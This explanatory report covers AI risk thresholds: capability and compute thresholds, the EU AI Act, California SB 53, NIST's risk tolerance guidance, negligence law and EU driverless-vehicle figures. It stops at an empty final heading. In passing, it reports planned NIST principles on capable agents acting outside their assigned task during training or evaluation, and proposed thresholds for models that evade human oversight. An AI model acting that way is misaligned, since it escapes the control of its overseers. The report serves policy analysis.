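# Developer risk thresholds and government requirements for AI

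## What a risk threshold is and how governments can set one

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm from an AI system, beyond which the company must not develop, release or keep using the system as it is. Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test what the model can do, estimate what harm could follow, and use the threshold to decide whether that harm is too likely or too severe for the release to go ahead. They face the same decision before a large training run and whenever a model already in use turns out to be more dangerous than the company thought.

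Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have published such limits for decades. General-purpose AI has no agreed equivalent. Governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit set out to identify the point at which risks become severe without mitigation, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that nobody has since published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. So a company usually has to choose its own limit, which the law sometimes relies on, even though a government may prefer a different one.

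### The terms

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. An example is a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that criminals use a model for an attack costing $1 billion. The claim that a model "could help hackers" specifies neither the probability nor the severity.

Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is willing to bear to reach its aims, and organisations often leave it vague. Google wrote in its 2018 AI principles that it would proceed with an application that carried a material risk of harm only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, count this as a very loose threshold, since its effect depends entirely on how Google applies it. They also offer a template for a precise threshold, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic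 damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Setting X at $1 billion and Y at 0.1 per year turns the tolerance into a risk threshold that somebody can check.

The company normally compares the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, with that threshold. Suppose an unprotected model would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of such an attack, and that account checks and filters stop nine attempts in ten. The residual risk is then about 0.1 percentage points, which is right at the threshold. If these safeguards actually stop only eight in ten, the residual risk is about 0.2 points, twice the threshold.

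Developers and regulators use acceptance criteria to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One such criterion is a risk threshold. Another is the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires an operator to keep reducing risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Many industries combine the two. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. ALARP applies to risks between those levels.

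Two other kinds of threshold use something easier to measure in place of risk. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, for example the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation that determines which models a rule covers, such as the EU's 10^25 operations. Companies do not always use these labels consistently. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what a model could do.

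### Why developers test for capability

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models publish policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, that set out their thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. A company can give a model a set of biology or hacking tasks and score the results. To estimate risk, it would also need to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how skilled they are, whether they would get past the safeguards and how well their targets could defend themselves.

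Aviation regulators could set failure rates because they had empirical data and understood how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, compares AI with aviation in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and concludes that capability thresholds are an effective compromise while risk estimates remain so uncertain.

The compromise leaves the developer without an estimate of how likely harm is. In a hypothetical example, a hundred groups a year want to use a model to make a pathogen, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success with the model's help. The yearly chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 100. If the developer restricts access so that only ten of the groups can use the model, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. The model's score on the biology test is the same in both cases, and it would stay the same if the number of hostile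 groups tripled.

Koessler and colleagues worry mainly that ignoring likelihood makes capability thresholds too restrictive, because attackers may lack access or society may strengthen its defences. But ignoring likelihood can also leave a threshold too lax if many more people want to misuse a model than when the threshold was set. Few companies were watching for such changes in 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' policies for the research group SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Ten of the 12 got 10% or less on monitoring changes in outside risk, such as the abilities of attackers.

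A company with one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology also cannot tell whether it is accepting the same risk in both, so it may focus its safety work in the wrong place. Some harms never show up in a capability test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give violations of fundamental rights as an example. They add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they are not based on a concrete harm scenario.

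None of the 12 companies in the SaferAI study expressed its risk tolerance as severity times probability, and all scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Many referred to "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without saying how much uplift that meant. An outsider could not work out from the published commitments what chance of disaster any of these companies would accept. The study scored only those commitments, so a company may have firmer figures internally, and several policies have changed since. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies write down a risk threshold first and use it to help set the capability threshold, so that the capability test corresponds to a known level of harm.

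### Five positions a government can take

A government can set the risk threshold itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This figure comes from a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular, which is guidance on meeting a rule, not the rule itself. But as Ziosi and colleagues note, the agency sets the acceptable frequency, not the manufacturers.

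Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has asked Congress for something similar. Its draft bill would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The bill would specify how severe the harm must be but describe its probability only as "imminent".

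Legislators can instead write an open standard such as "reasonable" or "acceptable" and leave regulators and courts to interpret it. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for specific uses on "high-risk" AI systems. Article 9(5) requires that their residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but gives no figure. ALARP, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", is similarly open. Its critics call it vague and blame it for both harmful risk aversion and stifling innovation. Regulators and courts can apply an open standard to new technology without a new law, but a developer may learn only after the fact that a regulator interprets it differently.

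A third option is to require developers to set their own threshold and justify it, so that the regulator can examine the justification without having to choose a number. The EU does this for the most capable general-purpose models through a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. A signatory defines its own acceptance criteria, adds a safety margin in case its tests are weak or its safeguards fail, and explains why it is going ahead with a release.

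California holds a developer to the risk thresholds it has published. The state's frontier AI law (unofficial copy from AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The weakness of this approach is that a company can limit its exposure to these fines by committing to less in its framework.

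Finally, a government can advise developers on thresholds or say nothing. The US standards agency NIST recommends that organisations define their risk tolerances but gives little guidance on how. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but no law required them to keep that promise. The White House and leading AI companies have since released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes as a voluntary path toward self-regulation. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the recent US agreements contain no thresholds to show when a company has broken the agreements. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps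 in AI safety and security, and the first is "Define the harms and acceptable risks".

A government can use several of these approaches at once. In its AI Act, the EU applies an open standard to high-risk systems and asks makers of general-purpose models to set their own criteria.

### What compute thresholds leave open

The best-known numbers in AI law, such as the EU's threshold for training compute, are easy to mistake for risk thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and classes it as posing systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

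California's compute threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenues, must publish a framework.

A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not under California's law. These compute thresholds determine which developers must assess risk, but they don't set an acceptable level of risk. Neither law treats a model above its threshold as too dangerous to release, or a model below it as safe enough. The EU's lower threshold therefore doesn't show that Europeans tolerate less risk than Californians.

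Lawmakers use computation because a company can measure and forecast it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But computation is only loosely linked to danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that better algorithms may produce high-risk systems with less computation, while some very large models may have only benign abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against using training compute alone. Both laws allow for this problem. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it, and must amend the threshold when changes in technology require it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year afterward, whether to update the state's definitions.

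### Three kinds of mismatch

A developer's risk threshold may be looser than the government's. For example, a developer might accept a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of some disaster where the law allows only one in a million. It must then cut the risk a hundredfold or keep the product off the market, even if its own policy permits the higher risk.

The developer may also be stricter and refuse to release something the law would allow. This often causes no conflict, because a legal limit on risk is a maximum and a company may stay below it. Conflict arises when the government itself wants what the company is withholding.

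A developer's threshold and a government's requirement may also measure different things, so that nobody can say which is stricter. This is usually the case with frontier AI. The table compares California's definition of a catastrophic risk with the harms that two developers named in their frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues recorded them in 2025.

| | Harm to people | Financial damage | Scope | Probability |
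|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property damage | A single incident of a listed kind | "Foreseeable and material" |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | None |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm in general | None |

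The table gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI is more permissive than California, even though OpenAI's figure is far higher, starting in the thousands. A company that accepted a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 5,000 people would be taking much less risk than one that accepted a one-in-ten chance of killing 40.

Even when both thresholds are numerical, they may not be comparable. Aviation measures risk per flight-hour, and nuclear power measures it per reactor-year. US regulators of rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit is only slightly higher than the old total of 90 in a million, although it is more than three times each separate limit.

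An AI threshold that covered only harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that took several years to build. If a threshold covered only marginal risk, meaning the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline, whether a system exceeded it would depend on the baseline. Two thresholds must therefore use the same harm, period and baseline before anyone can judge which is stricter.

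### Who should set the level

The case for governments setting the threshold is that an AI model can harm people who never used it and had no say in its release, such as those who die in an engineered epidemic or lose power in a cyberattack. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit, and better incentives. A company with a finished model has strong reasons to decide that its estimated risk is acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder. Setting the limit means deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Companies already make those judgements whenever they release a model, mostly without stating them.

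Developers can respond that they know more than governments and can act faster. They see what their models can do and how customers use them. Under SB 53, a large developer can rewrite its framework and need only publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, whereas changes to the state's own definitions go through yearly recommendations to the Legislature. But Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. Developers also lack some of the relevant knowledge, because governments hold the intelligence on hostile groups and on society's weak points.

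Developers' knowledge of how their models work is a good reason to let them help estimate the risk. But that knowledge gives them no authority over how much risk the public should bear, and the case for having governments decide that seems stronger.

A regulator that sets a numerical risk threshold needs the expertise to check each company's estimates, and a hard limit gives companies an incentive to underestimate their risks. Governments also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Across industries and jurisdictions, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

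Legitimacy also depends on a government stating its limit in public. The Cato Institute complains that the US executive can impose significant sanctions on an AI company without being bound by a specific statute or publishing its reasoning. Anthropic's draft bill would narrow that discretion. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that only a federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request, could suspend a model. But the law would regulate Anthropic, which drafted the limit, and reporters noted that the bill's bars of 50 people and $1 billion are high. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally define the thresholds, but that companies should do it where regulators have not, because a company that releases a model without a threshold has still accepted some level of risk.

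## The rule in NIST's framework: follow existing requirements, otherwise set a reasonable tolerance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST tells companies to follow their field's existing requirements on how much risk to accept and, where there are none, to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. For the most severe risks from AI, a US developer will often find no such requirements, so the meaning of "reasonable" matters a great deal.

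### The passage on risk tolerance

The passage is in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's first chapter, and begins by stating that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST explains that acceptable risk depends heavily on the application and changes as AI systems, policies and norms change. A 1% error rate might be harmless in a film recommender but intolerable in software that calculates drug doses. NIST also expects tolerances to differ between organisations because their priorities and resources differ.

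NIST then instructs organisations to "follow existing regulations and guidelines for risk criteria, tolerance, and response". These can come from "organizational, domain, discipline, sector, or professional requirements", which include far more than law. On this wording, a company should also follow non-binding guidance, and even its own earlier policies seem to count. A developer that has published a frontier safety framework already has an organisational requirement, and NIST would advise following it.

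Some sectors already have extensive rules or guidance. The OCC (2026), the federal agency that supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, with illustrative risk tiers. A bank that buys a model to approve loans can start with this framework. It is little help to the model's developer, which must decide what chance of someone using the model to make a pathogen is acceptable. A developer therefore has to apply NIST's rule to each harm separately. For example, it may have to follow privacy law strictly while setting its own tolerance for cyberattacks by the same model.

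Organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" where "established guidelines do not exist". They can use the framework's methods for managing and documenting risk only after they have made that decision. NIST acknowledges that its framework may be hard to use in some settings until people work out how to specify risk tolerances for AI, and frontier AI seems to be one of those settings.

NIST does set an outer limit on risk tolerance. When a system presents unacceptable risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. NIST's examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and "catastrophic risks".

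The words about catastrophic risk are hard to apply because they don't specify a probability. Read literally, they would require every developer that admits some chance of catastrophe to stop. NIST more plausibly means a substantial chance, but then the company still has to decide what counts as substantial. The sentence is clearer that stopping covers development as well as deployment, so a company can't respond to an unacceptable risk by cancelling the release and continuing to train.

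### The playbook's advice on go/no-go decisions

NIST's companion playbook suggests actions for each part of the framework. Its guidance on MAP 1.5, under which an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances, is more demanding than the framework itself. myctrl.tools' *MAP-1.5 Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented* reproduces this guidance, which advises a company to identify a "maximum allowable risk tolerance" above which it will not deploy a system, or will retire it early. This maximum is effectively a risk threshold. The guidance also suggests recording which regulations the company followed, what it assumed and how it arrived at the maximum.

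NIST wants the resulting "go/no-go" decisions to consider stakeholders' views but stay independent of their "vested financial or reputational interests". It's hard to see how a developer can keep that independence when its executives and investors stand to profit from a release. A company could give the decision to a committee whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome, though the committee would still work for the company.

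In its playbook, NIST suggests that a company may consider a no-go decision if a risk is prohibitively difficult to map. NIST also warns in the framework that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it low or high. So a developer that can't estimate the chance of a disaster shouldn't treat that chance as zero. But NIST describes all the playbook's suggestions as voluntary, and organisations can use as many or as few as they like.

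### Where the revision stands

A notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) states that NIST is revising the framework, and that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The risk tolerance passage mentions none of these subjects, so NIST could follow that instruction without changing it. NIST had not released a draft by October 2026. According to NIST's *Govern*, the agency will update the playbook only after revising the framework, so MAP 1.5 remains in place for now.

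NIST has been adding guidance around the framework. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile that will point critical infrastructure operators to specific risk management practices. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports plans for voluntary principles on managing incidents in which highly capable agents act outside their assigned task during training or evaluation. Once NIST publishes such documents, they become "existing guidelines" under its rule, and a developer can less easily claim that it found none to follow.

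### What "reasonable" could mean

NIST doesn't define "reasonable". It could mean a tolerance that suits the organisation's own aims, which fits NIST's definition of risk tolerance, but a frontier developer doesn't bear most of the risk. If criminals use its model to shut down a hospital network, the patients bear the harm. The playbook lists safety and wellbeing among the sources of risk a company should consider, alongside financial, business and reputational risks, but doesn't explain how to weigh other people's lives against the company's reputation.

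"Reasonable" could also mean what similar companies do, but frontier developers have so far set little precedent, since their published policies rarely state a probability. Other industries have numerical limits, but their limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, so a company could cite a precedent at either end of that range. A developer that accepted a 1-in-100 yearly chance of such an accident would still struggle to defend it as reasonable, because that is 10,000 times more permissive than the loosest of those limits.

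Courts were applying the word "reasonable" in negligence law long before NIST used it. US negligence law is mostly state case law, so it applies to an AI company even if no legislature has passed an AI statute. A developer with no AI rule to follow still has a legal duty to take reasonable care in many situations. NIST says risk practices should align with existing law, which includes that duty.

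### Negligence and the Hand formula

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused them harm. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge carrying flour had broken loose in New York harbour, a tanker's propeller had holed it, and it sank while the barge owner's attendant was ashore. Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). On his account, someone who omits a precaution is negligent if:

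B < P × L

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss, P × L, is $100,000, so the developer has a duty to take any precaution that would eliminate the risk for less than that. Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the developer should compare their cost with the reduction in expected loss. A filter that halves the chance reduces the expected loss by $50,000. The developer has a duty to install it if it costs $30,000, but not if it costs $80,000. After installing the filter, the developer repeats the comparison for the next precaution, using the remaining expected loss of $50,000.

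L includes losses to everyone the accident could foreseeably harm, and a company can easily leave most of those losses out. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduces draft guidance that would help organisations express technology risks, including those from AI, in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks. That is useful for allocating a budget, but a company that counted only the damage to its own finances and reputation would get a much smaller L than a court would.

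Courts seldom do this calculation, and a judge normally asks the jury whether the defendant took reasonable care. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors but doesn't combine them in an equation. For AI, the calculation would often be impossible anyway because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of harm.

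Even with a reliable estimate of P, a developer couldn't use the Hand formula as its risk threshold. Withholding a model is itself a precaution, and its cost is the value that the company and its users would lose. Suppose a model worth $500 million a year might cause an accident that kills 1,000 people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $10 billion. If no cheaper precaution were available, the formula would require the company to withhold the model only if the yearly chance of the accident exceeded 1 in 20. The loosest limit in other industries for an accident of that size is one in a million, which is 50,000 times stricter.

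The British ALARP rule is also stricter than Hand's formula, because it allows an operator to omit a precaution only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, while the formula allows it whenever the cost is greater than the benefit. The formula is most useful for identifying cheap precautions that a developer has no excuse for omitting, but it's a poor guide to how much risk the public should bear once the developer has taken them.

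### Why custom and compliance are incomplete defences

A developer might answer a negligence claim by showing that its competitors took no more care than it did. Hand rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the US east coast. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather reports that would have led them to shelter. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Hand held the tugs liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new and available device. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

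Industry custom is still evidence of what is reasonable, and a developer that does less than its competitors is in a weak position. But matching the industry average doesn't protect a developer. Hardly any company in the 2025 SaferAI study did well on monitoring attackers' abilities. If attackers became more capable and a company missed it, the company could not defend itself by saying that almost no other company was monitoring them either. A court would ask what monitoring would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented.

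Obeying a statute is usually only a minimum too. Under the *Restatement*, compliance is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prevent a court from finding negligence. Legislators may have written the statute before the danger was known, or to address a different danger. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld the damages won by a Vermont musician after an injection of an anti-nausea drug led to the amputation of her forearm. Federal regulators had approved the drug's warning label, but the Court held that this did not bar her claim that the warning was inadequate.

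The important exception is pre-emption, where a federal law displaces state claims. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the same court had blocked a patient's claims over a burst heart catheter, because Congress had barred states from adding to the requirements that federal regulators impose on approved medical devices. So how far complying with a future federal statute would protect an AI company depends heavily on whether Congress includes such a clause. Similarly, a developer should assume that obeying a state law that requires it to publish a safety framework is not enough to protect it from liability, unless the law provides otherwise.

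In a negligence case, voluntary guidance can serve as evidence of what a careful company would do. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warns that a draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that NIST's security publications have been turning into regulatory expectations for more than a decade, and that federal contractors must implement some of them. Those publications list specific security practices, so an outsider can check whether a company followed them. A plaintiff could use the risk tolerance passage against a company that never defined a tolerance, but the passage contains no figure that would show a tolerance was too high.

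A written tolerance can help or hurt a company in court. A company that documented a limit of 1 in 10,000, explained its choice and kept its estimated risk below the limit can show that record to a jury. If its staff had estimated 1 in 1,000 and it released the model anyway, the plaintiff's lawyers could obtain both the limit and the estimate. A company with no written limit has little evidence that it weighed the public's safety at all, so it seems short-sighted to conclude, as some companies may, that a vague policy is safer.

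### Where negligence works poorly

Negligence law influences a company through the damages it expects to pay, and no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, so under the Hand formula the developer should spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. A precaution costing $20 million that removed the risk would be worth taking for society but would lose the shareholders money. Insurance reduces this problem only up to the policy's limit.

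Causation is another obstacle, since a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack was 1% before a model's release and 1.5% after it. If the attack happens and nothing else is known, the chance that it would not have happened without the model is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or one in three. The plaintiff would lose, even though the release increased the risk by half. Statistics alone could support a claim only if the release more than doubled the risk. Evidence such as the attacker's chat logs could change the result, but it may be less clear if the attacker used several models and a textbook.

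Developers would also argue that a criminal's deliberate act caused the harm, not their model. Courts often accept this argument unless the crime was foreseeable. A company that has published tests of how well its model helps attackers would struggle to call an attack unforeseeable. Even so, judges may hesitate to recognise a duty to protect strangers from its users. Many US courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a business that lost a week's sales in a cyberattack might recover nothing if the attack damaged none of its property.

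A negligence suit usually starts after someone has suffered harm. That can work for frequent, moderate accidents, because the industry learns from each judgment what courts expect. But a developer facing a single, very large disaster can't learn the standard that way, so it has to choose its limit in advance, as the companies at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit promised to do.

### The Seoul commitments

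The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and companies from China, France and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, like NIST's framework, but are more detailed about what a company should do about thresholds.

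In paragraph II of the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also commit to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, monitor how close it is to doing so, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Under paragraph IV, a company further develops or deploys a system only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

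This commitment is firmer than NIST's advice in one respect, because signatories have promised in advance to stop. But they may define thresholds by model capabilities, safeguards or deployment contexts as well as by estimates of risk. A company can therefore keep the commitment by setting only a capability threshold, without ever stating what chance of disaster it accepts. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

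The Seoul text goes further than NIST's on who should have a say in setting thresholds. It says companies should define them "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". Companies don't need these actors' approval, and "as appropriate" lets a company decide that a particular question doesn't call for consulting its government. A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so a US developer could follow the text without consulting any government but its own, although a pathogen made with its model could kill people anywhere.

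Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object that private companies "must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough'". They point to Google, which reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided how to respond. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set such thresholds as well as test models against them, as independent bodies already do for food and medicines. Their involvement would also more convincingly meet NIST's requirement that go/no-go decisions stay independent of vested interests.

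The Seoul thresholds should also "align with relevant international agreements" to which a company's home government is party. Few agreements are specific enough to affect a threshold. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans states from developing biological weapons, but it doesn't set how much risk a company may accept that its product will help someone make one.

Governments meant to fill this gap. According to the UK government, countries at the Seoul summit agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI and to make proposals before the next summit, in France. The thresholds could have covered models that help people acquire chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no thresholds. Its main declaration concerned inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined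 to sign it.

Frontier companies made two new voluntary commitments at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but these cover other subjects. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reports that the companies committed to sharing an understanding of how people use AI, to inform policy on matters such as jobs, and to testing models in more languages and contexts. Multilingual tests could improve a company's estimate of residual risk, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, but they don't determine how much residual risk the company should accept.

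In New Delhi, 89 countries and the EU also endorsed a declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Its themes include skills, access to AI, trustworthiness and energy efficiency, but not an agreed limit that developers could align their thresholds with.

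## Governments that give a number: automated driving in the EU and generative AI in China

The European Commission has published an indicative death rate for driverless vehicles, and China's standards agency has set pass marks for generative AI services such as chatbots. Few other governments have specified a number for how safe an AI system should be. However, the EU lets a manufacturer justify a different measure, and the Chinese pass marks mainly concern prohibited content.

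### Precedents in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators based their limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour. A manufacturer can estimate the failure rate of one system far more easily than the accident rate of a whole aircraft.

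The British nuclear limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year apply alongside the requirement to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that numbers matter less in Britain than in the US or France, because British operators mainly have to meet that broader requirement. US operators must show that the chance of reactor core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French limit is ten times stricter. In all three countries, the regulator decides how much risk is acceptable and the operator must prove that its plant is safe enough.

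### The EU's figure for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of vehicles that drive themselves without a human driver supervising. It covers vehicles that work within a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two points or park themselves. A manufacturer must get a national authority's approval for the automated driving system before putting that type of vehicle on the market.

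To get approval, a manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable" risk. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service and situation. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria for the residual risk, taking into account any available accident data, data on carefully driven vehicles and the state of the technology.

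The number appears only in a footnote to that requirement. The Commission suggests that manufacturers could consider a limit of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, based on current EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use "other metrics and method" if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The Commission left the footnote unchanged when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

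In its guidance on the regulation, the JRC, the Commission's in-house research service, calls the figure an example and lists injury rates, collision rates and the energy of impacts as other possible measures. So the binding requirement is the comparison with human driving, and the figure illustrates one way to meet it. If the buses on a route killed one person per 50 million hours, a driverless shuttle that killed one per 10 million hours would meet the footnote's figure but kill people at five times the rate of the service it replaced, and an approval authority would have good reason to reject it.

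Because the figure is per hour, a slower vehicle can meet it with more deaths per kilometre. For a shuttle averaging 20 km/h, one death per 10 million hours is one per 200 million km. For a motorway truck averaging 80 km/h, it is one per 800 million km, a quarter of the shuttle's rate.

The Commission is much firmer about how a vehicle must behave in particular situations. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian from view, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

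For a car that cuts in ahead, the Commission uses a formula to determine which collisions the vehicle must avoid. The required time to collision, if neither vehicle changed speed, works out as:

closing speed ÷ (2 × maximum braking) + reaction time + half the time the brakes take to reach full force

For an ordinary vehicle with seated, belted passengers, the Commission assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, this gives a threshold of 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. If the other car cuts in more than 1.64 seconds before a collision would occur, the automated vehicle must avoid it, provided the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. An engineer can test this on a track in an afternoon, which is not possible for a death rate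 of one per 10 million hours.

### How much driving would prove the figure

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each operate for 3,000 hours a year runs for a total of 3 million hours a year. At the indicative rate, the fleet would cause an expected 0.3 deaths a year, or about one every three years.

A year without a death is weak evidence that the fleet meets the limit. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). A fleet exactly at the limit would have a 74% chance of a year without deaths, and one with three times that death rate would have a 41% chance.

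To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^-7, the manufacturer needs enough hours without a death that a fleet with a rate of exactly 10^-7 would have only a 5% chance of matching it. That requires λT to be about 3, so T is about 30 million hours, or ten years of driving for this fleet. If one person dies during that time, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours, or nearly 16 years. Manufacturers also update their software well within ten years, and it's unclear how far an old version's record applies to a new one.

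EU law has also kept these fleets small. Since 2022, it has limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking. Because parking speeds are no more than 30 km/h, the Commission can demand more than it does on the road, and it requires the system to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests.

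### What manufacturers use as evidence instead

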